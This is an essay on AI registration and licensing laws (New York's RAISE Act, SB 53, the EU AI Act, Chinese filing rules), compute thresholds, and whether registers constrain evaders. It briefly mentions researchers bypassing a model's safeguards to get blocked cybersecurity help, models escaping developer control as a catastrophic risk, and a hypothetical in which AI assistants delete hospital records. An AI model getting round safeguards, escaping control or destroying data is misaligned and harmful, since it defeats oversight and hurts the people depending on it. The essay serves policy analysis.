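# Whether registration regimes can reach the parties who cause harm

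## What registration and licensing require, and which AI laws use them

A registration regime requires certain people to identify themselves to the state when they take up an activity that could harm others. Governments keep registers of cars, companies, guns and hazardous chemicals, and since 2023 several have written similar rules for the companies that develop the largest AI models. A common objection is that people who mean harm, or don't care whether they cause it, won't register. The strength of that objection depends on who causes the harm, whether the state can find unregistered actors, and whether those actors need something only a law-abiding supplier can provide. It also depends on what the law requires people to do, since "registration" can refer to quite different duties.

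*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of proposal for regulating AI: disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. Disclosure requires a company to give information to the public, for example by putting a safety document on its website. Registration requires it to give information to the government, such as its name, address and owners, but it may proceed without waiting for approval. Licensing requires the company to get the government's permission before it acts, for example before it launches a newly trained model, and the government can refuse that permission or withdraw it later. In auditing, an examiner checks the company's systems or conduct, which is relevant here only where a law adds it to the other duties.

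Guha and colleagues warn that these textbook categories are malleable, and the AI laws support this. New York words its filing duty like a licence, and China's filing duty often works like one.

They also ask whether complying with a proposed rule would materially reduce the harm at a feasible cost, and whether compliance is possible at all. Their example is the 2023 worry that chatbots would help amateurs make bioweapons, which prompted calls both to register language models and to license them. They argue that if open models spread faster than laboratories and suppliers of raw materials do, controls on the laboratories and suppliers may work better than controls on the models. These questions have held up better than their assessment of the risk, which was based on models that are now about three years old and is a weak guide to current ones.

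### The parts of a register

Every registration law specifies who must register, what event triggers the duty, what the registrant must file, and the penalty for not filing. An office receives the filing and, if it has the staff, checks it. With cars, the owner registers before driving on public roads, files a name, an address and a vehicle number, and pays a fine if caught without plates. Much of the enforcement depends on the plates, since any police officer can see when a car has none. Chatbots have no equivalent, because nothing on the screen shows whether the developer has filed anything.

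The trigger is the hardest part of an AI registration or licensing law to write. Legislators cannot easily define "dangerous model", so most of these laws use the amount of computation that went into training, which developers can calculate.

### Measuring a training run in FLOP

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication or addition, on numbers with a decimal point. The total number of FLOP used to train a model measures the size of the training run, and a compute threshold is the total above which a legal duty applies.

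For a language model there is a simple estimate:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments of the training text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about 4 more operations.

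Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 as an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download, run and modify its trained parameters. Meta trained the model's 405 billion parameters on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its estimated training compute is 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That is nearly four times the European Union's threshold of 10^25 but well below the 10^26 threshold in New York and California. Meta would have needed about 41 trillion tokens to cross 10^26 with a model of the same size.

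The formula needs adjusting for some models. If a model uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token, only those active parameters count. The formula also leaves out the computation used to produce answers during reinforcement learning, in which a scoring system rewards the model's good answers. New York's definition of a frontier model, in the New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026), counts the original training run together with any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. A company that applied the formula only to its first run could therefore wrongly conclude that it was under the threshold.

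### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act creates a register of AI developers. Governor Kathy Hochul first signed it on 19 December 2025, a week after President Trump signed an order aimed at overriding state AI laws, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). She signed the final version on 27 March 2026. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* explains that the amendments brought the Act's thresholds into line with California's. The state opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, Infobae reported, and the companies covered must register by 1 January 2027, when the Act takes effect.

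The Act defines a frontier developer as anyone outside government who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 FLOP. A large frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Only large frontier developers have to register, and they must do so if they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model wholly or partly in New York, even if their head office is elsewhere. The New York State Senate's text of the amending bill excludes academic research at the state's accredited universities, as well as Empire AI, a research consortium.

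What they file is modest. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* gives the full list:

- the company's identity and every name under which it does business;
- its principal address and the address of each New York office;
- its owners, which for a private company means everyone with 5 percent or more, now or in the past five years, and for a listed company only holders of 50 percent or more;
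- three contact persons.

The statement contains no information about the model. The company renews the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes owner or the facts change, and pays a share of the office's running costs.

Developers disclose information about their models separately. A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework that sets out how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The Act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The developer must also send the state a summary, normally every quarter, of the risks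 from its internal use of its own models. Frontier developers of any size must publish a basic transparency report with each new model. They must report a critical safety incident, such as a theft of model weights that leads to injury, within 72 hours. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.

A new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) inside the state's Department of Financial Services is responsible for the checking. It has barely started work. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reported its first full-time hire in September 2026, with staff from elsewhere in the department already working on the Act. The state budget sets aside $10.4 million to carry out the law, according to Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*. Attorney General Letitia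 James announced a separate enforcement unit on 17 November, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported. DIGIT must publish the list of companies that have filed, so outsiders can notice if one is missing. The public can also report suspected incidents to DIGIT.

News reports usually quote the larger penalties, which are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The New York State Senate's *Violations* (2026) lists the failures by large frontier developers that carry these penalties, including failing to publish or transmit a required document, report an incident, or follow their own safety framework. Before the March amendment, the maximums were $10 million and $30 million, according to Counsel Stack's *N.Y. General Business § 1422* (2026).

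The law sets a different and much smaller penalty for not registering. After notice and a hearing, DIGIT may fine a company $1,000 for each day without a filing, plus whatever the company owes towards the office's costs. A full year without a filing would lead to $365,000 in fines. National Law Review treats the two penalties as distinct, but they may overlap, because a registration statement is arguably a document that the company had to transmit, and section 1428 adds its daily fine to any other penalty. It is unclear how the state will interpret this. A spokesperson declined to say how the state would proceed against companies that fail to register, according to The Paypers, a trade news site.

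The Act's million-dollar penalties apply only to large frontier developers. A start-up with $200 million in revenue that trains a model using more than 10^26 FLOP must also publish a transparency report and report incidents. If it does neither, the Act's penalty section provides no fine, although other state laws might.

By the definitions above, New York registers large frontier developers and does not license them. Under the registration duty on the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) page, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current statement on file. This resembles a licensing rule, but section 1428 gives DIGIT no ground for rejecting a complete statement and no power to revoke one.

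### The other laws in late 2026

| Law | Status | Disclosure to the public | Information to the state | Permission needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, RAISE Act | Effective 1 January 2027 | Yes | Yes, with a register of large developers | No |
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Yes | Incident and risk reports, no register | No |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Effective at the start of 2027 | Yes, plus independent audits | Incident reports | No |
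| EU, AI Act | In force | Summary of training content | Yes, notification above 10^25 FLOP | No |
| China, filing rules | In force | Some | Yes, filing and security assessment | In practice, for public chatbots |
| US order of 2023 | Revoked January 2025 | No | Yes, above 10^26 FLOP | No |

California's SB 53 covers the same two tiers of developer as New York's Act. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* finds that the two laws require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports. California allows 15 days for incident reports where New York allows 72 hours, and its attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer. SB 53 lacks a register, so no company has to enrol and no official can check a list for missing names. Its incident reports do go to the state, which places them with registration under Guha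 and colleagues' distinction, but the law as a whole is best classed as a disclosure law with reporting duties. So is Illinois' SB 315, which The Paypers describes as similar to California's law but with independent audits of safety compliance.

The EU's AI Act is a registration law for the largest models. A provider whose general-purpose model passes 10^25 FLOP of training compute must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The law then presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", and heavier duties follow, including risk assessment, security and the reporting of serious incidents. The provider can contest that presumption, and it does not need permission to release the model. If a provider fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can designate the model itself once it learns of it. Fines run to 3 percent of worldwide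 annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the Commission has been able to impose them since August 2026. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, the maximum fine would be $600 million, about 200 times New York's maximum for a single violation.

China's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, apply to services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, regardless of how much computation they use. Providers must file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, within ten working days of launch, and the filing includes the type of algorithm and a self-assessment. Providers who refuse to correct a violation face fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan and a suspension of updates. The generative AI rules of August 2023 added a security assessment for chatbots and similar services that can influence opinion in the same way. This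 is formally still a filing duty, but companies have generally waited for the regulator to accept the filing before opening such a service to the public, so in practice it works as a licence. The generative AI rules do not cover models that a company uses only internally.

In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the government about any training run above 10^26 FLOP, including how they protected the model and its safety test results. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. Anyone who acquired or owned a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and computing power. These were registration requirements, and companies did not need permission to proceed. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and a further federal order, of June 2026, rules out mandatory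 licensing. The state laws fit awkwardly with this policy, and Mondaq notes the tension between New York's separate standard and the administration's push for a single federal law.

### Whom a register reaches and whom it misses

Each of these laws divides the people it might concern into five groups. One group registers, and in New York it should include OpenAI and Anthropic, which The Paypers names among the companies that must use the portal.

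Other developers do not know that they have to register. New York counts affiliates' revenue and the computation used in later modifications when determining whether a developer is "large", so a small laboratory inside a rich conglomerate can qualify without realizing it. National Law Review advises companies to write a memorandum recording their computing assumptions, group revenue and links to New York, which suggests that it is not always obvious whether a company qualifies.

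Avoidance means lawfully arranging an activity so that the duty does not apply. A developer might stop training at 9 × 10^25 FLOP or keep its model out of New York. Evasion means doing the regulated activity while unlawfully staying off the register, as when a company trains above the threshold, earns enough to count as large, and does not register. Registering with false information is similar to evasion, and section 1428 applies the same daily fine until the company corrects it.

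The last group is outside the jurisdiction. Its boundary is unclear because a law can cover more people than officials can reach. New York's Act covers any frontier model "operating" even partly in the state, which on a literal reading includes a foreign open-weight model running on a computer in Albany, but collecting a fine from its developer could be hard. The EU partly addresses this problem by requiring foreign providers to appoint a representative inside the Union. China's regulator can have non-compliant foreign services blocked.

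These groups call for different remedies. Publicity and clear guidance can bring in companies that have never heard of the duty, but not companies that are hiding. A lower threshold catches some avoiders, but evaders would ignore it too. To reach evaders, the state needs either a way to detect them and a penalty that deters them, or help from a gatekeeper, a third party such as a seller, bank or cloud provider that can refuse to deal with the unregistered.

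Coverage is therefore a better measure of how well a register protects people than the number of registrants. Coverage is the share of the harm at issue that comes from parties the regime registers or detects. New York could enrol every company subject to its Act and still have low coverage if most of the harm came from smaller models or from abroad. Many people who might do harm with AI have none of these duties because they do not develop it. A fraudster who uses a registered company's chatbot, for example, does not have to file a statement, and a developer register can reach him only through that company.

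## The case that registration binds only those who comply

The fullest statement of the objection comes from a debate about licensing AI. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked the US Congress for an agency that would license AI development above a certain scale. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University, argued against such proposals that year in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. They opposed "non-proliferation", the policy of letting only a few licensed companies build the most advanced models so that the government can oversee them. The core of their argument also applies to registration, though parts of it don't because registration is a milder duty.

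### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

The argument runs as follows:

1. Anyone willing to break the law can ignore a licence requirement and train a model anyway.
2. To catch such people, the government has to watch the data centres where training happens, for example by making operators report any customer who uses more than a set amount of computing power.
3. Training a model of a given ability keeps getting cheaper, so the watching has to extend to smaller training runs and needs the cooperation of more countries.
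4. Eventually too many people can afford such a model for any government to police them. Licensing therefore buys a few years at most.
5. Meanwhile only a handful of companies can lawfully build advanced models, and that concentration creates risks of its own.

The case depends mostly on falling costs. The 2023 essay notes that training an image classifier of constant quality became 44 times cheaper between 2012 and 2019. It also estimates that Falcon, then one of the most capable open language models, cost less than $1 million to train on 384 Nvidia chips over 60 days. At the rental prices the essay quotes, $1.44 to $4.10 per chip per hour, that much computing would cost between $0.8 million and $2.3 million, so the estimate holds only with a price near the bottom of the range or a bulk discount.

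Falcon was also small by the standards of current law. Even at their maximum rated speed, those chips could have performed only about 6 × 10^23 FLOP in 60 days, less than a hundredth of New York's threshold. The example shows that useful models were already cheap to train in 2023, but not that a newcomer could cheaply train one large enough to fall under New York's Act.

Narayanan and Kapoor anticipated this reply. They accepted that a licence only for the largest training runs might be more feasible, but thought that enforcing it against unwilling developers would still take extraordinary government powers. If models become dangerous at some fixed level of ability, cheaper training will eventually let developers reach that level while staying below any threshold a legislature is willing to set. But if the danger comes mainly from the newest and largest models, the legislature can raise the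 threshold as models grow, and the number of companies above it will stay small.

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, is one of two later restatements of the argument by the same authors. It adds that non-proliferation is brittle, because a society that relies on keeping an ability scarce loses its defence as soon as someone leaks one company's model weights. They prefer resilience, by which they mean preparing society to withstand harm and recover from it.

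Their next essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), answers the journalist Derek Thompson, whose *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) asks whether AI is a normal technology. It puts the gap between the best models and those that anyone can download or pay to use at "a few months". The earlier figure of a few years was for the time until training becomes too cheap to police. A gap of months is still awkward for legislators, since New York's Act, for example, takes effect more than a year after it was first signed.

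Kapoor and Narayanan agree, however, that a delay of a few months can be useful. They think testing models before release, if done well, could give defenders time to prepare. But they object that keeping dangerous abilities out of circulation for longer would require a government to restrict open-weight models and even paid access to capable ones, and to decide which models companies may release. They compare this with the US government's attempt to control encryption software, when it restricted exports, proposed built-in access for the authorities and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer. Court rulings and executive action later undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

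They also concede that controls on nuclear weapons were at least somewhat enforceable, because such weapons depend on enriched uranium, which is very hard to do without. They therefore accept that a state can restrain unwilling actors who need something scarce. But they think AI has no such physical bottleneck, and they regard export controls on chips as a modest measure that does little to stop dangerous abilities from spreading.

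Narayanan and Kapoor support incident reporting, whistleblower protection, and transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems, so they do not oppose every duty in New York's Act. These measures give the public and the state information without restricting who may build a model.

### What an agency can do with a register

Guha and colleagues add objections that would hold even if every developer meant well. The first is that the office receiving filings may be unable to verify them. A developer may make claims about a model that only an in-depth audit can check, and the office may lack the staff or legal authority to conduct one. In the US register of clinical trials, almost 55 percent of sampled trials broke the reporting rules, and officials were reluctant to punish anyone.

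New York avoids part of this problem by asking for very little information, which an official can check against ordinary company records. An official would find it harder to establish whether a company that hasn't filed has trained a model above 10^26 FLOP, and other companies' statements don't reveal that.

Deciding who must register is also difficult. If the criteria are broad, the office receives more filings than it can check carefully, so it overlooks errors and may miss the few models that matter. Guha and colleagues point to Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. It held more than 120,000 models when they wrote and holds far more now. Companies can design around narrower criteria. When the United States restricted exports of powerful chips to China, Nvidia designed slower chips that fell below the limit. A developer could likewise adjust a model so that it fails an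 official test but keeps the ability the test was meant to detect.

Nvidia's slower chips were a lawful way to avoid the rule, and legislatures sometimes want that kind of avoidance. A developer that stops training early and ends up with a weaker model has arguably reduced the risk, but one that gets the same ability from less computation has only avoided registration. Guha and colleagues say that regulators will have to tell these cases apart, which takes technical knowledge of unregistered models.

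They also warn that a register can reduce what the state knows. Much of the public understanding of large models comes from researchers and volunteers who work on open ones, and a registration duty that burdens them slows that work. This objection applies only weakly to New York's register, which leaves out smaller companies and accredited universities' research. It would apply more strongly if the state lowered its thresholds to catch small but capable models, because the state would then have more filings to check and more of them would come from people whose research it needs.

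Guha and colleagues also report benefits of registration, citing a study that found hedge funds misreported less after they had to register. A register also helps an agency work out which model an incident report refers to and whom to contact about it. But both benefits involve only registered parties, so they don't resolve the worry about those who stay off the register.

### The costs to companies that obey

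A rule that evaders ignore can still burden everyone else. Kapoor and Narayanan object that government restrictions on what AI companies may release fall on the makers of a tool and not on the people who misuse it. The public also loses the tool's ordinary uses.

For example, in June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets for AI policy* recounts that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Access to Fable 5 returned after nineteen days. The order followed reports that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to perform cybersecurity tasks Anthropic had meant to block. Anthropic answered that other models on the market could already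 do the same.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in that answer, but more than a hundred security specialists supported it in an open letter. Their organiser, Alex Stamos, was more measured in an interview, *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos Export Ban* (Hendrix, 2026). He said Mythos was probably the best model for finding software bugs, but far from unbeatable. If the specialists were right, the order deprived lawful customers of a product while attackers could use another. However, the order was an export control, a much heavier measure than a register.

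The sceptics worry more that a few companies will end up with the whole market. The 2023 essay lists several consequences. If thousands of applications run on one model, one security flaw exposes all of them. Employers who screen applicants with the same model may all reject the same person. The few companies would influence what people can say to a chatbot and perhaps what they come to believe. They would also gain political power, because they could dismiss critics as outsiders who don't understand the technology.

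Tom Wheeler, who chaired the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) from 2013 to 2017, reached a similar view from experience at an agency that oversees more than three million licences to use radio frequencies. In *Licensing AI is not the answer* (Brookings, 2024), he writes that broadcast licences carried conditions meant to promote competition and a diversity of voices, but that the industry gradually eroded them. The licences came to protect the businesses that held them. The comparison with AI is loose, because radio frequencies are scarce in a way that models are not, but the political mechanism he describes, in which companies that hold a valuable permission lobby to keep it valuable, doesn't depend on scarcity.

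In medicine, Guha and colleagues cite a median cost of $1.1 billion to bring a new drug to market in the United States, and a finding that makers of new high-risk medical devices faced serious competition only from established firms. Both mostly reflect the cost of research and trials, which also protect patients. For licensed professions, a 2015 White House report found that licensing reduces employment in the occupations it covers, but studies of health care found that the quality of service improved.

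*The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023), a Stanford HAI policy brief by the same team, says licensing could harm public safety by putting the heaviest burden on developers with the fewest resources, including those who do useful safety research. Some people who want more government action now design their proposals to limit this risk. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, says any measure should avoid disadvantaging the more cautious laboratories or creating an authority that could concentrate power in a few companies.

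These costs are a much stronger objection to licensing than to a register like New York's. Any company large enough to have to register can easily afford the filing. The Act's other duties cost more, but California imposes very similar duties without a register.

### False assurance

Critics also argue that a register can make the public less safe by giving a false impression of control. Guha and colleagues raise this concern about disclosure, noting that US Customs and Border Protection at first left a heavily used facial recognition system out of its public inventory of AI tools, which would have misled anyone who relied on the inventory. They also describe experiments in which advisers gave more biased advice after disclosing a conflict of interest, while the people they advised felt less comfortable rejecting it.

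The same could happen with a register of AI developers. People who see a company on New York's published list might assume the state has examined its models, but registration doesn't involve an examination. Officials might also point to a complete list as a success even if most of the harm comes from parties who were never on it.

Such a mistake does damage only if people act on it, for instance if legislators delay funding other defences because they believe the register has dealt with the problem. Narayanan and Kapoor have a similar worry about non-proliferation, which they think draws attention away from defences closer to the point of attack, such as controls on the materials for bioweapons. New York's register is too new to have had any such effect, so the worry about it rests on the analogy with non-proliferation. The state can reduce the risk by saying on the published list that a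 filing is not an approval.

### Why "offenders will ignore it" is not enough

The objection that offenders will ignore a registration rule holds only if the state cannot detect breaches or cannot penalize them heavily enough. Without that premise, the objection would apply equally to every prohibition. Burglars ignore the law against burglary, but the law still deters some people who would otherwise be tempted and allows the police to arrest others.

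Narayanan and Kapoor do supply such a premise. They use points about data centres and falling costs to argue that detection will get harder until it becomes impractical. Shorter versions of the objection omit this premise and include only the observation that criminals don't register.

The comparison with burglary has a weakness that favours the sceptics. Burglary victims call the police, but a failure to register has no victim to report it and may go unnoticed for years. If the state learns about an unregistered developer only because its model has helped someone kill people, the register has done nothing to prevent the deaths, and the criminal law would have applied without it. A register therefore helps against evaders only if the state can find them before the harm occurs.

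Wheeler argues that "pirate AI" is as possible as pirate radio, because anyone can download an open model and alter it. One unlicensed station that the FCC shut down during his time there consisted of a laptop and an ordinary transmitter in a Brooklyn attic. The FCC can enforce the licence requirement against people who ignore it because a station must send out a signal to reach listeners, and the commission's vehicles carry direction-finding equipment that can trace it. A person who runs a downloaded model on a private computer sends out no such signal, and this difference supports Wheeler's conclusion about open models better than his example does.

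Detection also has to lead to a penalty that matters. A full year of New York's daily fines is less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company required to register. A company that wanted to stay hidden would worry far more about publicity, or about the Act's larger penalties if those turn out to apply.

### Whether a rule can be both unenforceable and stifling

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, objected that Narayanan and Kapoor's two main charges are hard to reconcile, because a licensing rule that developers can ignore shouldn't stifle competition. He allowed one exception, a rule that hampers some developers but not enough of them to achieve its purpose.

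That exception is close to what the sceptics have in mind. Suppose ten developers build advanced models and the state introduces a costly licence. Two ignore it and carry on undetected, so the state can't enforce the rule against them. The other eight obey, and the expense drives four of them out of business. Competition has fallen, and any harm the two evaders were causing continues at the same level. Lawbreakers now make up a third of the developers instead of a fifth.

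This answer works only if the four that left were fairly harmless, since otherwise their departure would have reduced the harm. The two evaders must also be unable to take over the lost business. If they could sell openly to banks and hospitals without a licence, the licensed companies would have no protected market, and the industry would not become concentrated as Narayanan and Kapoor predict. Their warning about concentration therefore implies that a licence constrains everyone except those who can manage without lawful customers, investors or employees.

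The dilemma barely arises for a register as light as New York's, because filing is too small a burden to stifle anyone. The sceptic therefore has to argue that registration is useless for reducing a harm, which is true only when the people who evade it cause most of that harm, need nothing from registered parties, and leave no trace that the state could find independently.

The argument holds only if all of these conditions are met. If registered companies cause much of the harm, the state can address that harm through them. If evaders need a supplier who obeys the law, that supplier can refuse to serve them. If evaders leave a trace, as a radio station does, inspectors can follow it.

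A criminal who runs an open-weight model on his own computers comes close to satisfying the conditions about supply and traces. The model's developer may well be on a register, but the criminal needs nothing more from the developer once he has the file, and outsiders cannot easily see what he does. By contrast, a company that trains a model above 10^26 FLOP in a rented data centre depends on a landlord and an electricity supplier, and hundreds of its employees know about the project. How much of the harm comes from people like the criminal is an empirical question, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves complain of a "striking dearth of knowledge" about how threat actors use AI.

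## The case that registration also constrains those who stay off the register

Advocates of an AI register accept that most wrongdoers won't sign up. In *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) expected "most if not all compliance" to come from people who mean no harm. They argued that a register would still help against those who do, because a developer who dodges such an undemanding rule gives the police a reason to look more closely. Their proposal and its successors suggest four ways in which a register could constrain people who aren't on it. Some are much stronger than others, and American constitutional law limits one of them.

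### What the advocates would register

Legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, former California Supreme Court justice Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and technology publisher Tim O'Reilly proposed a national register of generative models. It would cover models at or slightly above the level of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Developers would give the government a confidential description of each model's size, training methods, training data and known abilities, but not the model itself. The law would also forbid anyone to deploy or use a model that should have been registered but wasn't.

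Registration proposals were mainly meant to let the state see what companies are building, which Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, calls legibility. She argues that a regulator can buy a car or a medical device and take it apart, but outsiders can't rebuild a frontier model and know mostly what its developer chooses to disclose. She therefore puts the threshold where officials' knowledge runs out, whether or not danger begins there. The state could extend the register to smaller models later if they turned out to need regulating. This partly answers the complaint that a compute threshold misses small but harmful models, but the register alone offers no protection against them.

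*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024), which Hadfield co-wrote, gives the most detailed design. A developer would register a model before releasing it to the public and would confirm or update the entry twice a year. The entry would include the number of parameters, the training compute, the amount and origin of the data, the security around the model, and the results of any safety tests the developer had run. McKernon and colleagues reject licensing and compulsory safety standards for now because they think methods for testing AI models are too immature to support them. They concede that developers have good reasons to avoid registering, and that a register without penalties may be neither accurate nor useful.

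### An offence that comes before the harm

If no law requires registration, officials who learn of a secret training run usually can't charge anyone until the model contributes to some other crime. A registration duty lets them act earlier, because the offence is complete once the deadline passes without a filing. The state has to show only that the duty applied and that the register has no entry.

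Under American gun law, a prosecutor may need to prove little to convict someone of possessing a weapon that isn't registered to them. In *United States v. Freed* (1971), the U.S. Supreme Court considered such a charge over hand grenades. Prosecutors had to prove that the defendants had the grenades and knew what they were, but not that they meant to hurt anyone or knew the grenades were unregistered.

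In *Freed*, the Court reasoned that hardly anyone would be surprised to learn that possessing hand grenades is not an innocent act. It distinguished *Lambert v. California* (1957), in which it had overturned the conviction of a woman who didn't know that Los Angeles required people with felony convictions to register with the police. Training a large model is an ordinary business activity, so a court might be less severe with a developer who didn't know about the duty, and a small laboratory that had never heard of a register could make a complaint similar to Lambert's. New York largely avoids this difficulty because its penalty is a fine that follows notice and a hearing.

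The size of the penalty also matters. McKernon and colleagues favour fines set as a percentage of annual turnover, citing the EU's data protection law, which allows up to 4 percent. For a company with $500 million in revenue, 4 percent is $20 million, about 55 times what New York could collect in daily fines over a year.

A developer who never releases a model might escape the duty to register. McKernon and colleagues would require registration only before public deployment, so a company could train a dangerous model and use it privately without committing an offence. New York's Act covers development as well as deployment.

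The offence makes an early tip from a whistleblower more useful, because officials can act on it before anyone is hurt, but it does little to make such a tip more likely.

### Customers who must check

Advocates of registration rely mainly on customers to constrain unregistered developers. Under the 2023 proposal, a company that uses an unregistered model breaks the law along with the developer. McKernon and colleagues develop this rule into their main method of enforcement and treat fines on developers as secondary.

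This argument draws on three American rules. Employers must check that a new worker may work in the country, and they face penalties if they knowingly hire someone who may not. Banks must verify who their customers are and where their money comes from. Pharmacies must check that a licensed practitioner wrote a prescription for a controlled drug before supplying it. In each case the state relies on a gatekeeper that is easy to find and has a business to lose, even though the people being checked, such as unauthorized workers, may be hard to trace.

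For AI, the check might work as follows:

1. A developer registers a model and receives a unique number and a digital certificate.
2. The registry publishes a searchable list of registered models, while the technical details stay confidential.
3. A bank that wants to use the model looks up the number before signing a contract.
4. If the bank uses an unregistered model that should have been on the list, it pays a fine that depends on its turnover and on how much it used the model.

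If companies could buy only from registered developers, a developer that didn't register would lose a bank's business even if no official had noticed the omission. Every business customer would have its own reason to check the register, whereas a tax agency can audit only as many people as it has auditors for. Foreign developers, whom a state may struggle to fine, would also need to register before selling to companies in the country.

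Hadfield adds that the check could work as an "off-switch". If one developer reported a dangerous ability that others hadn't tested for, officials could suspend the registration of the affected models, and customers would have to stop using them. To make this quick, a customer's software might check the registration each time it sends the model a request.

A broad power of suspension would make registration close to a licence, which McKernon and colleagues say they don't want, and would bring back some of the drawbacks of licensing. Limiting suspension to false filings, or to emergencies that a court can review, would reduce the problem.

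Customers also can't check whether a model has to be registered. The duty applies only above a threshold of training operations, which a bank has no way to count, so an evader can say that its model is too small. McKernon and colleagues suggest that developers would give their large customers a contractual guarantee that the model either is registered or demonstrably doesn't qualify. The customer could sue over a false guarantee, but a developer willing to break the registration law may also be willing to lie in a contract. A cautious customer might refuse every model without a registration number, but that would shut out small developers who are exempt.

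McKernon and colleagues also propose a logo that developers could show the public. At one point they call it a "stamp of approval", which would encourage the false assurance that critics fear. A plain registration number would serve the same purpose.

The mechanism works best against people who want to sell to businesses. McKernon and colleagues say so too, and think prosecuting every member of the public who uses a chatbot would waste state resources. It does almost nothing against a fraudster who has already downloaded an open-weight model, because he has no business customers who could turn him away. Hadfield leaves open whether a company should have to check the registration of an open-weight model that it runs only internally. She says such models are considerably smaller than GPT-4 and so fall outside the frontier. That was already doubtful for Llama 3.1 405B, whose estimated training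 compute exceeds most outside estimates of GPT-4's.

Registers for guns, chemicals, phone calls and companies offer evidence on whether gatekeepers actually check registration. Chip makers and cloud providers could act as gatekeepers at an earlier stage, by refusing to supply unregistered training runs.

### From an incident report to an owner

A register can also help investigators after something goes wrong. Under ordinary business law, a registering company must name someone to receive legal papers, so that an injured customer knows whom to sue. McKernon and colleagues want to connect the AI register to an incident database, so that officials can match each report to a model and its developer.

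Suppose three hospitals report that their scheduling assistants, all from different suppliers, deleted patient records in the same week. If the suppliers identify the model they built on, an official can look it up in the register, see that all three products run on it, and call its developer the same day. Without a register, each hospital would have to trace the fault through its own supplier, and perhaps nobody would notice the common cause.

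This helps mainly with developers who have registered, but it can expose others. If the suppliers name a model that isn't on the register, officials know that it is either exempt or unlawfully missing, and the suppliers can tell them whom they paid for it. Officials have less to go on when someone uses a model anonymously. A fraudulent email doesn't identify the model that wrote it, and a criminal can remove identifying marks from a file he controls. Many unregistered models would also be lawfully below the threshold, so a missing entry wouldn't by itself indicate an offence.

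New York's register is poorly suited to this work because it lists companies rather than models. An official would have to find the developer's name elsewhere, such as in a transparency report, before using the register to contact the company.

### A smaller pool to search

The last mechanism is that honest registrations make evaders easier to find. Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly describe it as a way to separate scrupulous developers from people who merit closer scrutiny. An invented example about computing clusters shows that the gain can be large.

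Suppose a country has 1,000 large clusters. The operators of 10 of them are evasive: they are hiding an unlawful training run and won't register. The other 990 are honest. Without a register, inspectors who choose a cluster at random have a 1 percent chance of finding an evasive operator.

Now suppose that the state creates a register and 950 of the honest operators sign up. The other 40 haven't heard about it or haven't got round to it. That leaves 50 unregistered clusters, of which 10 are evasive, so a random check of those 50 finds an evasive cluster 20 percent of the time. In general:

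chance of finding an evader = evasive clusters ÷ (evasive clusters + honest unregistered clusters)

In the next table, the number of honest operators who register varies. The last column gives the average number of checks inspectors need to find their first evasive cluster if they never check the same cluster twice.

| Honest clusters registered | Clusters left to search | Chance that one check finds an evader | Average checks to find the first |
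|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 990 | 1,000 | 1% | 91 |
| 495 of 990 | 505 | 2% | 46 |
| 792 of 990 | 208 | 5% | 19 |
| 950 of 990 | 50 | 20% | 5 |
| 980 of 990 | 20 | 50% | 2 |

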